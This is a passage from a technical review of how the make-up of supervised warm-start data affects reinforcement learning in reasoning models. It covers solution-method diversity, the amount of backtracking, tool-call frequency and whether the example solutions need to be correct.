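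A 150-million-parameter model that had been trained on all three formats was writing almost everything as TinyGSM code before the end of its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training, a sign that it had lost some ways of reaching an answer.

Reinforcement learning usually favored the format that was most accurate at the start, but there were exceptions. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM, and reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining hardly changed the starting shares, but the resulting model settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. This second model finished with a lower score than the first and got worse near the end.

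The format a model settled on also depended on its size. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same three formats as the first small model, shifted to writing its solutions in prose, even though prose had been its rarest format and TinyGSM its most accurate. It still finished with much higher accuracy than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model could reason correctly in ordinary language, while the smaller one depended on the simpler code.

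A penalty for drifting from the starting model slowed the shift to TinyGSM in some runs. With PPO, a penalty ten times stronger preserved some prose answers, kept pass@64 steady and gave about the same pass@1. With GRPO, the model still converged on TinyGSM. GRPO was also less stable, and in one run accuracy dropped sharply while the model was switching from prose to TinyGSM.

### Why the outcomes differ

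Differences in reward explain much of the contrast. In the finite-field task, each method earns much more reward on one type of problem, so forward reasoning becomes more common on evaluation problems and less common on inversion problems. GSM8K has no such division. If code earns more than prose on most word problems, a model that maximises reward should end up using code everywhere.

This doesn't explain the runs that settled on a less accurate format. In those runs, a format's early lead may have helped it become still more common. The same parameters produce all the answers, so reinforcing a format on some problems makes it more common on the others.

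The mixed model in the finite-field study may also have collapsed onto one method. With the fivefold learning rate mentioned earlier, its final reward was 54%. A model that used one method for everything would get about 55%, the average of 99% on one problem type and 11% on the other. Doubling the penalty for drift brought the reward back to 96% with groups of eight rollouts, but it stayed at 52% with groups of 16. The researchers tracked only the reward in these runs, so the collapse is a guess. If it is right, training settings can make a model use one method for everything instead of matching the method to the problem type, even when the examples are ideal.

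Later work leans towards strategy collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes standard RLVR as concentrating on ever fewer strategies, leaving fewer ways to solve a given problem. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports a partial collapse. It groups the traces for 50 training problems by structure and finds that RLVR leads to a small set of rigid patterns instead of a single path.

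But a model that sorts its methods perfectly by problem type uses only one method on any given problem, so on a single problem it looks the same as a model that has collapsed to one method. To tell them apart, a developer has to compare the methods used on different types of problem. The difference matters when the mix of problems changes, because a model that has sorted its methods still has both, and a collapsed model may not.

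### New steps or new words

Few real datasets contain solution methods that differ as clearly as forward and backward reasoning. The easiest way to add variety is to have another model reword the solutions, but this doesn't change the reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested whether rewording is enough by comparing it with EquivAug, their method for changing the solution steps.

For a word problem, EquivAug turns the solution into an arithmetic expression, rewrites it using a rule of algebra, checks the new expression with a solver and has a language model put it into words. In one GSM8K problem, a man writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The original solution calculates 3 × 2 = 6 pages per friend per week, 6 × 2 = 12 pages per week in total and 12 × 52 = 624 pages per year. Regrouping the expression could give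 the same answer through different intermediate quantities: 2 × 52 = 104 letters per friend per year, 3 × 104 = 312 pages per friend and 312 × 2 = 624 pages in total.

For logic problems, EquivAug rewrites the premises, for example by replacing "if A then B" with "if not B then not A" or by changing their order. It then gives the rewritten premises to Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, which often finds different proofs for equivalent premises because its search is sensitive to the form of its input. A language model then puts each proof into plain English.

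Liu and colleagues compared these rewrites with three alternatives: the benchmark's own solutions, paraphrases by a stronger model, and correct solutions resampled from a model that had already learned the benchmark's solutions. To measure diversity, they sampled five solutions to each test problem after SFT and calculated the reasoning path divergence (RPD) between them. A language model first summarises each step of two solutions, and an embedding model turns each summary into a vector, so that similar steps lie close together. If the shorter solution has steps $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and the longer one has steps $b_1,\dots,b_n$, then

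$$\text{RPD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\bigl(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\bigr)$$

RPD is the average distance between each step of the shorter solution and the most similar step of the longer one. The table gives RPD after SFT, followed by accuracy after GRPO. FOLIO is a benchmark of logic problems whose answers are true, false or uncertain.

| Benchmark and model | Benchmark's own | Resampled | Paraphrased | Rewritten (EquivAug) |
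|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.113 / 76.87 | 0.082 / 74.37 | 0.032 / 74.52 | 0.120 / 76.95 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.156 / 83.00 | 0.109 / 80.66 | 0.193 / 82.90 | 0.209 / 83.09 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.095 / 72.47 | 0.062 / 71.87 | 0.105 / 75.20 | 0.110 / 76.35 |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.000 / 64.08 | 0.500 / 64.97 | 0.128 / 62.56 | 0.172 / 65.41 |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 / 75.61 | 0.134 / 68.97 | 0.126 / 72.51 | 0.175 / 78.27 |
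| FOLIO, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 / 73.39 | 0.088 / 74.28 | 0.121 / 75.17 | 0.172 / 75.61 |

The rewritten solutions rank first in all six rows, leading paraphrases by an average of 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on FOLIO. On GSM8K, paraphrases had given every model its highest accuracy after SFT, so choosing a dataset by SFT score would have selected the wrong one each time.

However, four of the six leads over the runner-up are under half a point. In a separate test, what appears to be the same EquivAug setup with Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 75.06 instead of 76.95, a difference larger than five of the six leads.

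Liu and colleagues also report that methods with higher RPD tended to rank higher after GRPO, with average rank correlations of 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.67 on FOLIO, although the published FOLIO scores give 0.60. These are rough indications because with only four methods, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.

Some of the FOLIO results don't fit the diversity explanation. The benchmark supplies only labels, so "the benchmark's own" solutions contain no reasoning and have an RPD of almost zero. With Qwen2.5-3B, they still outperformed both the resampled and the paraphrased traces. The highest RPD in the table, 0.500, came from a model that switched between very short answers and long restatements of the premises. Liu and colleagues do not regard this switching as real diversity. Developers can therefore use RPD to help compare datasets, but someone still has to read the solutions.

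### Evidence from larger datasets

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) ran the largest test of this idea so far in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They selected from existing solutions instead of writing new ones, using fixed rules to split each solution into steps, label each step (as calculation, verification or backtracking, for example) and record how often and in what order the labels occurred. The researchers chose 50,000 solutions whose records differed widely from one another and another 50,000 whose records were close to the average, all from one pool of correct solutions to logic puzzles. They then trained one copy of OLMo3-7B on each set in the same way.

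After GRPO, the model trained on varied traces scored 16.9 points higher in pass@8 than the other model on puzzle types absent from SFT. Across all types, it solved 1,133 puzzles that the other model missed, while the other model solved only 53 that it missed. Selecting varied solutions also helped when a single model wrote every candidate solution to a set of reasoning problems, raising average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

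These gaps overstate what a developer would gain in practice, because the comparison set was deliberately narrow. Random selection is a fairer baseline. On three public datasets, Zhang and colleagues compared their selector with random choice and several other selection rules, including some based on wording or embeddings. Their selector's average score was higher in every comparison, by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms. Most conditions had only one training run. The labelling rules also use the text of the trace, so some of the measured variety may still be in wording.

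The evidence on the mechanism is thinner. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied traces had both right and wrong answers in 54.7% of its groups on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 46.9% for the other model, although its accuracy was slightly lower. GRPO should benefit from more mixed groups because it learns from differences in reward within each group. But the test used only 64 problems, so the difference is five problems.

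### How SFT and reinforcement learning change the number of paths

If varied examples help, SFT should increase the number of ways a model can reach a correct answer. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) tried to count these ways. They sampled 256 solutions to each competition problem from published models at different stages of training, then grouped solutions whose text overlapped heavily. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect groups per problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter models.

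| Training | AIME 2024, correct / incorrect | AIME 2025, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 |
| SFT only | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 |

SFT increased the number of correct paths, and reinforcement learning removed most of the incorrect ones. Matsutani and colleagues think this is why SFT followed by reinforcement learning works well. Reinforcement learning usually removed some correct paths too, as it did on AIME 2025, but on AIME 2024 the SFT model kept all of its correct paths after reinforcement learning.

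The counts are only a rough measure of the number of methods. The grouping relies on shared runs of characters, so two wordings of one method can count as two paths. A model with more correct answers can also end up with more correct groups. The published models came from different teams with different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either stage.

SFT can also narrow a model's output, even when the examples are correct and close to the model's own style. *POPE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on very hard problems, warm-started a model on correct traces that began with a short piece of a reference solution and continued in the model's own words. The model's output became much less random and stayed that way. The model later solved fewer of the hard problems than one trained with POPE's own method, which supplies the same kind of opening as a hint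 during reinforcement learning.

### Methods that no example showed

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge during reinforcement learning, and they found a limit on combining known ones. They used GRPO to train models on chained problems of three to five parts, in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. A model improved substantially if its SFT examples had included two-part chains, but not at all if they had included only the separate parts. *rSIM* (2025) reports a related pattern in ordinary base models. Those with 0.5 billion parameters showed no strategies such as self-reflection and gained little from reinforcement learning, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters showed some and gained more. Model size could also explain that difference.

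Abdulsalam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can go further and teach a model to merge steps it learned in pretraining. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters with simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a string to a target letter within 256 tokens, and included some strings too long to reduce within that limit one rule at a time. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge rules, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" in a single step. These merged steps became common only after about 5,000 iterations, while the finite-field study trained for only 500 to 1,000 steps.

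A repeat of the test had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. The SFT examples showed how to remove one gate at a time. With GRPO, the model then produced correct shortcuts that removed several gates at once, including one kind that training had never required.

Whether GRPO learned the merged steps depended on how the pretraining data had arranged the basic ones. It learned to compress reductions when the data contained long runs of them, but mostly failed when the data contained about as many reductions scattered among other moves. This fits the result on chained problems, where the model needed to see some chaining before it could do more. In both studies, reinforcement learning extended procedures that the examples had at least begun. Neither study includes a case like a forward-only model discovering how to work backward.

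### Putting the mixture together

A warm start should therefore include, for every important type of problem in the reinforcement learning set, at least one method that still works on harder problems. A method's accuracy on short problems is a poor guide to whether it will work on longer ones. In the finite-field task, the awkward method solved about 60% of short problems and almost no long ones.

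Before reinforcement learning, a developer can test a candidate mixture on a small scale by fine-tuning the model on it and sampling solutions to problems as hard as those planned for GRPO. The developer then tabulates each method's success rate on each type of problem. If different methods work best on different types, the dataset should include all of those methods, and the fine-tuned model has to use each one often enough for GRPO to compare them. If one method works best on every type, examples of the others may do little except risk the model settling on a worse method.

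The random assignment of methods in the finite-field study suits a developer who doesn't know which method works best for each type of problem. A developer who does know could pair each type with its best method in the examples, so the model wouldn't have to learn the pairings during GRPO, but it would then get no practice with the alternatives.

A dataset can show varied methods with only a few solutions per problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used one per problem and varied the method across the dataset. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 75.1% after GRPO with up to five solutions allowed per problem and 73.1% with up to 20. Applying one algebraic rewrite to a solution also worked better than applying several in a row, probably because heavily rewritten solutions read unnaturally. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*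 likewise favours a small number of challenging SFT examples, because too many can weaken useful structure from pretraining.

How much a better mixture will help on a real task is hard to predict. The gap of more than 35 points was measured with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three seeds, on an artificial task where the wrong method is almost useless. On GSM8K and FOLIO, where any of several methods can work, changing the steps instead of the wording added one to three points on average. The larger gains reported by Zhang and colleagues come from models of up to 7 billion parameters, mostly with one run per condition. A developer whose model is much larger, or whose problems don't divide clearly into types, has little direct evidence and should treat the small-scale test as part of building the dataset.

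## Choosing how much backtracking, checking and tool use to show

Two example solutions can use the same method but show different amounts of searching. One goes straight to the answer, while the other shows the solver trying something, noticing that it fails and going back. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) observed that two models of the same size gained very different amounts from identical reinforcement learning. They proposed that habits like noticing a failure and going back largely determine how much a model gains.

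### Four habits

Gandhi and colleagues used PPO to train the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers using the four basic arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similar, low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

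Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy climbed. To find out what filled the extra length, the researchers had another language model count four behaviours in each response:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks an intermediate result | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Backtracking | Drops an approach that has failed and tries another | "This approach won't work because..." |
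| Subgoal setting | Breaks the problem into smaller steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
| Backward chaining | Works from the goal towards the starting numbers | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." |

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen used verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining more often than Llama did. It also used all four more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times its size, which still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased along with its accuracy, while Llama showed little of either.

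That is only a correlation, so the researchers gave Llama the habits through a warm start, which they call "priming". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to 1,200 Countdown games for each of five datasets, and the researchers used 1,000 from each for training. One dataset showed all four behaviours, one showed only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one of the others. Two control datasets contained no reasoning. One had empty traces, and the other had traces of placeholder tokens, matched in length to the traces with all four behaviours.

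All five datasets with backtracking led to large gains in reinforcement learning, and Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. After a warm start on the controls, Llama finished at about 30–35%, roughly where it had finished without a warm start, so extra length alone did not help. The empty traces even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

After the warm start with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning also made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. Subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the examples had paired them only with backtracking. This looks like the strategy selection that Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe.

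All five datasets included backtracking, so the experiment didn't test whether verification alone would have been enough. The controls contained no reasoning, so comparing against them can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of seeing ordinary Countdown arithmetic.

In a second experiment, Gandhi and colleagues had a model rewrite mathematical web pages as questions, thoughts and answers. One set of 8.3 million tokens was rich in the four behaviours, and another of the same size had very few. They continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after pretraining on the other. Both sets contained real mathematics, so the difference probably came from the behaviours.

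### Counting the backtracks

If examples should show some backtracking, how much is enough? Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, worked with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on eight kinds of puzzle. They first ran reinforcement learning on each puzzle without any SFT, which gave these accuracies:

| Puzzle | What the model has to do | Before | After RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
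| List functions | Infer a rule from examples and apply it to a list | 19.9 | 71.2 |
| Self reference | Count the consistent ways in which seven statements about each other can be true or false | 13.4 | 64.8 |
| Color cube rotation | Track the colors of a cube's faces as it turns | 28.6 | 62.9 |
| Countdown | Reach a target number | 0.4 | 47.9 |
| Advanced geometry | Calculate angles and other properties of triangles | 1.5 | 30.9 |
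| Zebra puzzles | Work out who owns what from a list of clues | 25.4 | 26.5 |
| Arc 1D | Infer a rule that changes a row of colored cells | 1.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku | Fill a 9 × 9 grid | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers then collected short solutions from these trained models, fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on the correct ones, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Accuracy was higher than with reinforcement learning alone on every puzzle except Countdown and Sudoku. Those two are classic search problems, which a program can solve by trying possibilities in order and backtracking from dead ends, and the short solutions contained little of this kind of search.

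For Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D, Cai and colleagues wrote programs to generate traces with a controlled number of backtracks. In Countdown and Sudoku, a solver explores the tree of possible moves. The path to the solution becomes a trace with no backtracks, and the program adds a backtrack by inserting a detour into a wrong branch. In Arc 1D, a detour consists of applying a wrong rule, comparing the result with the examples and trying another rule.

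One of the Countdown traces has a target of 124. It starts with 47 − 27 = 20 and 20 × 10 = 200, then tries 200 − 47 = 153. After a check shows that 153 is not the target, the trace returns to 200 and finishes with 200 − 76 = 124.

After the warm start, every model went through reinforcement learning on its own puzzle. The best number of backtracks differed:

| Puzzle | Possibilities to search | RL alone | No backtracks | Best number | Score with best number |
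|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | A small pool of rules | 23.4 | 90.8 | 0 | 90.8 |
| Countdown | Ways of combining 4 to 6 numbers | 47.9 | 38.9 | 1 | 69.7 |
| Sudoku | Digits for 30 to 60 empty cells | 0.0 | 14.4 | 5 | 28.9 |

The best version of each model beat QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model from Alibaba, which scored 24.0% on Arc 1D, 51.5% on Countdown and 0% on Sudoku. Training on flawless solutions led to Countdown accuracy nine points lower than using no examples. Flawless solutions worked best on Arc 1D, where accuracy fell as the number of backtracks increased.

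The Countdown result also held for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B. Its score rose from 35.2% with no backtracks to 47.6% with one, then fell below the no-backtrack score, to 32.1% with two and 29.3% with three.

### Why larger searches need more detours

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracks. But the untrained model's accuracy was 1.8% on Arc 1D, 0.4% on Countdown and 0% on Sudoku, so by that measure the puzzles were almost equally hard. They differ much more in their number of possibilities. Four Countdown numbers allow about 3,900 sequences of operations that use them all, and six allow about 21 million. A Sudoku grid with dozens of empty cells can be filled in vastly more ways.

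A simple calculation shows why the size of the search matters. Suppose that a solution takes *n* decisions and that the model gets each one right with probability *q*. Suppose also that it always notices a wrong choice, and that after going back it has the same chance of choosing correctly. If it can afford to go back *b* times, it reaches the solution with probability

$$q^n\sum_{j=0}^{b}\binom{n+j-1}{j}(1-q)^j$$

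For *q* = 0.8, this gives:

| Decisions | No backtracks | Up to 1 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 32% | 94% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27% |

With three decisions, a model that never backtracks succeeds half the time, which gives reinforcement learning plenty to learn from. With 30 decisions it almost never succeeds, so only about 1% of GRPO groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers. Allowing five backtracks raises that share to 92%. Real models don't always recognise a wrong choice, so the numbers in the table are not forecasts for any puzzle, but they show that the ability to recover can matter far more on a long problem than on a short one.

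In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove a related result about examples that contain no mistakes. They treat reasoning as a walk through a network. The walker starts at a fork with *W* branches, each *K* stages long, and must reach a target at the end of one of them. To leave a wrong branch, it must retreat through all *K* stages. At each stage, one connection continues the retreat and *L* others lead back towards the dead end.

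The shortest correct paths never enter a wrong branch, so SFT on them doesn't teach the walker to backtrack. With $W$ branches of $K$ stages and $L$ misleading connections at each stage, the walker then needs a number of steps proportional to $W L^K$. RLVR with a length penalty lets the walker take wrong turns and learn to back out of them, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to $WK$. For $W = 3$, $K = 3$ and $L = 5$, $W L^K$ is 375 and $WK$ is 9. SFT on the RLVR-trained walker's traces also teaches backtracking.

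The proof covers a very simple model that chooses each step from the previous one alone and ignores the target. It also compares SFT with RLVR rather than studying SFT followed by RLVR, so it alone can't explain why warm-starting on flawless Countdown solutions was worse than no warm start. This may have happened because SFT on traces that never backtrack makes a real model less likely to backtrack, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer successful recoveries to reward. In Wei and Kim's network, the untrained walker already steps backwards sometimes.

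Cai and colleagues report that Countdown outputs averaged 109 tokens when the training examples had no backtracks and 796 when they had one. The example that reaches 124 is well under 200 tokens long, so a model that had seen one backtrack per solution had apparently learned to make many. In Arc 1D, the average rose from 270 tokens to 474, 665 and 889 as the number of backtracks per example went from zero to three, or about 200 tokens for each backtrack. The model seems to have kept making false starts because its examples contained them.

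The Sudoku results don't change smoothly with the number of backtracks. Training worked to some extent with none but broke down with one and with ten. The token limit may explain the failure with ten, because Cai and colleagues allowed at most about 8,000 tokens for long traces, and solutions with five or ten backtracks averaged more than 7,600. Even solutions without backtracks averaged 4,700. The limit doesn't explain the failure with one backtrack. The researchers also note that the best number for Sudoku varies by model, so five won't be best for every model.

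Mathematics has no solver that can list every wrong branch, so for a small test on MATH, a set of competition problems, Cai and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the official solutions to include one mistake, its discovery and a recovery. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 25.7% with the rewritten solutions and 20.8% with the originals. Part of that gain could come from the rewriting, because a language model wrote one set and people wrote the other. A fairer control would have had the stronger model rewrite the solutions without adding a mistake.

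### Wrong traces and mismatched traces

Countdown traces can teach a model to search even when they end in the wrong answer. Gandhi and colleagues made a version of their all-four-behaviours dataset that contained only failed solutions. After reinforcement learning, Llama performed as well with this version as it had with correct solutions.

Cai and colleagues found much the same with traces from QwQ-32B. They sorted its Countdown attempts into correct answers, wrong answers and attempts without a readable answer, and warm-started a separate model on each set. The three models' rewards converged during reinforcement learning, and even the two trained on failed attempts finished slightly ahead of the model without SFT.

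The short solutions from the eight puzzles gave similar results. On every puzzle except self reference, incorrect solutions moved the final score in the same direction as correct ones, though not necessarily by the same amount. In a Countdown test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the models trained on correct and incorrect solutions finished at 37.5% and 40.5%, respectively.

Then the researchers shuffled the best set of synthetic traces for each puzzle, so that each problem came with the solution to a different one. The traces still had the right form and number of backtracks. After reinforcement learning, all three models scored 0.0%. On Countdown and Arc 1D, only models trained on fewer than about 5,000 shuffled examples gained any reward, and the gain was negligible and took 60 to 80 steps to appear.

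A failed Countdown attempt still uses the numbers in the problem and compares each result with the target. A shuffled trace does neither, so a model trained on shuffled traces learns that the solution doesn't depend on the problem. In one output, such a model tries a few calculations, says it made a mistake, goes back a step and claims success at 933. Its final answer is an unrelated expression that uses 36 twice. These models almost never earn the reward for a correct answer, which leaves reinforcement learning too little reward to restore the link between problem and solution.

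A dataset can therefore still be useful when many of its answers are wrong, but not when a bug pairs problems with the wrong traces. Checking for this bug takes minutes. For Countdown, a script can confirm that each trace uses only the numbers in its problem, and for other tasks someone can read 50 random pairs.

### Tool calls

Agents that can run code can also search by testing an idea with a short program, reading the output and deciding what to try next. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a common failure called interaction collapse, in which the model does nearly all its reasoning in text and runs code only for a trivial check at the end.

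The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 five starting points, then applied the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to each. Two starting points had no SFT, and the other three each used a different SFT dataset. The first, ReTool, was made by turning calculations in text solutions into code. The second, DemyAgent, contains solutions from a model specialised in programming. The third was the researchers' own set of 45,000 solutions written by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

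| Starting point | Tool calls per example | Tool use during RL |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | – | Very little |
| No SFT, with reward only for correct answers that used a tool | – | Rose, then fell back to shallow checks |
| ReTool | Mostly 1–2; 0.1% of examples have more than 10 | Rose, then dropped to a low level |
| DemyAgent | Mostly 1–2; under 2% have more than 10 | About 4 calls |
| ASTER, 45,000 examples | At most 1 in about half; at least 9 in about 9% | Heavy throughout |

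The models that started from ReTool and DemyAgent did no better after reinforcement learning than the model without SFT. The ASTER model did best. About half of its SFT examples had at most one tool call, so a minority of long, interactive solutions seems to have been enough for the model to keep using tools interactively.

The three datasets also differ in size and in who wrote them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of tool calls. Zhang, He and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by warm-starting models on different subsets of their own examples: the 22,000 solutions with at most one call, the 37,000 with at most five, the 4,000 with at least nine, and the full set. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the 4,000 scored highest on AIME 2025, followed by those trained on the full set, the 37,000 and the 22,000. The model trained on the most interactive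 examples also maintained the highest entropy during reinforcement learning, a sign that it kept exploring.

The smallest set involved the least SFT, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that less SFT can leave a model better prepared for reinforcement learning. But that can't explain why the larger sets did better among the other three. A more serious concern is that the researchers did not give every group the same problems. Solutions with nine or more calls probably come from harder problems on average, which may account for some of the advantage.

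The researchers used the 4,000 most interactive examples for their final models. The table compares the original models, which reasoned in text alone, with the tool-using versions after each stage.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 72.7 | 48.1 | 43.6 |
| 4B, after SFT | 54.6 | 43.3 | 27.4 |
| 4B, after SFT and RL | 85.0 | 73.3 | 53.9 |
| 1.7B, original | 38.3 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
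| 1.7B, after SFT | 19.0 | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| 1.7B, after SFT and RL | 59.6 | 47.5 | 26.3 |

As in *AdaReasoner*, the scores after SFT predicted the final results poorly. The warm start lowered the 4B model's AIME 2025 score by 18 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 30. Early in reinforcement learning, the models made fewer tool calls per problem while their accuracy rose, so training removed some of the excess calls by itself.

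How many tool calls a model should learn to make depends on how many it will be allowed in use. Zhang, He and colleagues trained one model with a limit of 10 calls per attempt and another with a limit of 50. When they allowed only two calls at test time, the 10-call model scored 51.5% and the 50-call model 32.3%. With 256 calls allowed, the 10-call model scored 77.7% and the 50-call model 83.0%.

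Frequent tool calls seem to work best when each is small. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same 4B model, each fine-tuned on 16,000 solutions from a different stronger model. The two stronger models were about equally accurate, but GPT-OSS-120B calculates in many short pieces of code, while MiniMax-M2.7 writes longer, self-contained programs. The version trained on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions made 29.3 calls per problem and wrote 37,200 tokens. The version trained on MiniMax-M2.7's made 1.2 calls, wrote 68,300 tokens and was less accurate. Long programs give a small model more chances to make errors, which it then uses tokens to debug.

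Too much tool use in the examples can lower a model's accuracy when it has no tools. After SFT on tool-using solutions alone, the 4B model's text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses ran out of tokens. The model still wrote programs, made up their output and reasoned from it. When Cheng and colleagues mixed in text-only solutions, text-only accuracy recovered to 49.0%, and the scores with tools hardly changed.

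The choice of problems matters too. Cheng and colleagues selected problems on which GPT-OSS-120B was much more accurate with tools than without, so the tool calls in its solutions were more likely to have contributed to the answer. Training on the model's solutions to these problems gave 75.0% on HMMT 2025 with tools, compared with 69.6% for randomly selected problems.

### When the habit loses its purpose

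Backtracking can turn into the pseudo aha moments that Chen and colleagues describe, as it did in the shuffled Countdown model. *HaPRL* (2026), a project on agents that search images, removed traces full of recovery phrases before SFT, because models keep using such phrases after SFT and then repeat them in endless loops during reinforcement learning. Tool use can cause similar problems. In one of the runs by Cheng and colleagues, a checkpoint that made frequent but poor tool calls collapsed during reinforcement learning.

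*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports that reinforcement learning still worked after a warm start on repetitive or badly formatted traces. The developers filtered out redundant thoughts anyway, because clean examples made training more stable and gave better final results.

Counting behaviours is therefore a weak way to judge a dataset. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), a study of chess, found no clear link between the use of reasoning strategies and success, and found that examples of tree search written out in words did harm. Counts can also fall while the model is still searching. Late in its Countdown training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so a classifier that looks for explicit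 verification would record a decline.

The chess result also limits how far the Countdown findings generalise, because backtracking is worth showing only if the model can recognise a dead end. In Countdown, a model can immediately check whether its result equals the target, such as whether 153 equals 124. A chess player has no such test for a move and must judge the resulting position.

### Setting the amount

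To decide how much backtracking to show, a developer can start by counting the wrong turns a competent solver makes on typical problems from the reinforcement learning set. If a program can solve the task, it can also count its own dead ends. Otherwise, the developer can sample correct solutions from a strong reasoning model and count how often the model abandons an approach in each and returns to an earlier step. The count only suggests a starting point, because nobody has directly tested this way of choosing, and Cai and colleagues found their best numbers by trial.

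If the first sensible approach usually works, as in Arc 1D, the examples should go straight to the answer. One backtrack per solution is a reasonable start for problems with a search space about the size of Countdown's, and about five for problems closer to Sudoku. The developer should then test a lower and a higher number with short reinforcement learning runs. The Sudoku results show that guessing at the values in between is risky.

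Problem sets usually mix easy and hard problems. If every solution backtracks the same number of times, a model could learn to make false starts on problems that don't need them, as seems to have happened in Arc 1D. It would probably work better to match the amount of backtracking to each problem's difficulty, with direct solutions for easy problems and backtracking in hard ones. This is an inference from the puzzle results, since each puzzle dataset used a fixed number of backtracks.

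The detours also have to fit within the token limit for reinforcement learning. If direct solutions to a Sudoku take 4,700 tokens and the limit is 8,000, only 3,300 are left for searching. A model that learns to search more widely than its examples, as the Countdown model apparently did, will need more tokens than the examples use. When many rollouts reach the limit, the developer can raise it, shorten each step or show fewer detours.

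Each time a trace backtracks, it should show a plausible mistake on that problem, a check that exposes the mistake, and a return to the last correct step. A script can often test this. In Countdown, it would confirm that the rejected result misses the target and that the next calculation starts from the number named as the return point.

For tool-using models, the evidence best supports a warm start on a few thousand solutions to problems where the tool improves accuracy, with many short tool calls in each solution. The limit on calls during reinforcement learning should match the limit in deployment. If the model will sometimes have to work without the tool, some of the warm-start solutions should not use it.

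## Deciding whether the example solutions must be correct

Most teams throw away traces that end in the wrong answer before they build a warm start. The Countdown results suggest this may be unnecessary, since failed attempts prepared a model for reinforcement learning about as well as successful ones. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested the idea much more widely on school word problems. They put mistakes into up to 100% of the examples, and GRPO undid almost all the damage.

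### Breaking solutions on purpose

The researchers wanted mistakes that a model would make. They trained OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with 1 billion parameters, with a tiny warm start and some GRPO on GSM8K, then collected 601 of its wrong solutions. Two of the researchers sorted these by hand, and six types of error covered 93.5% of them. A program then inserted one such error into a correct GSM8K solution and recalculated every later step that depended on it.

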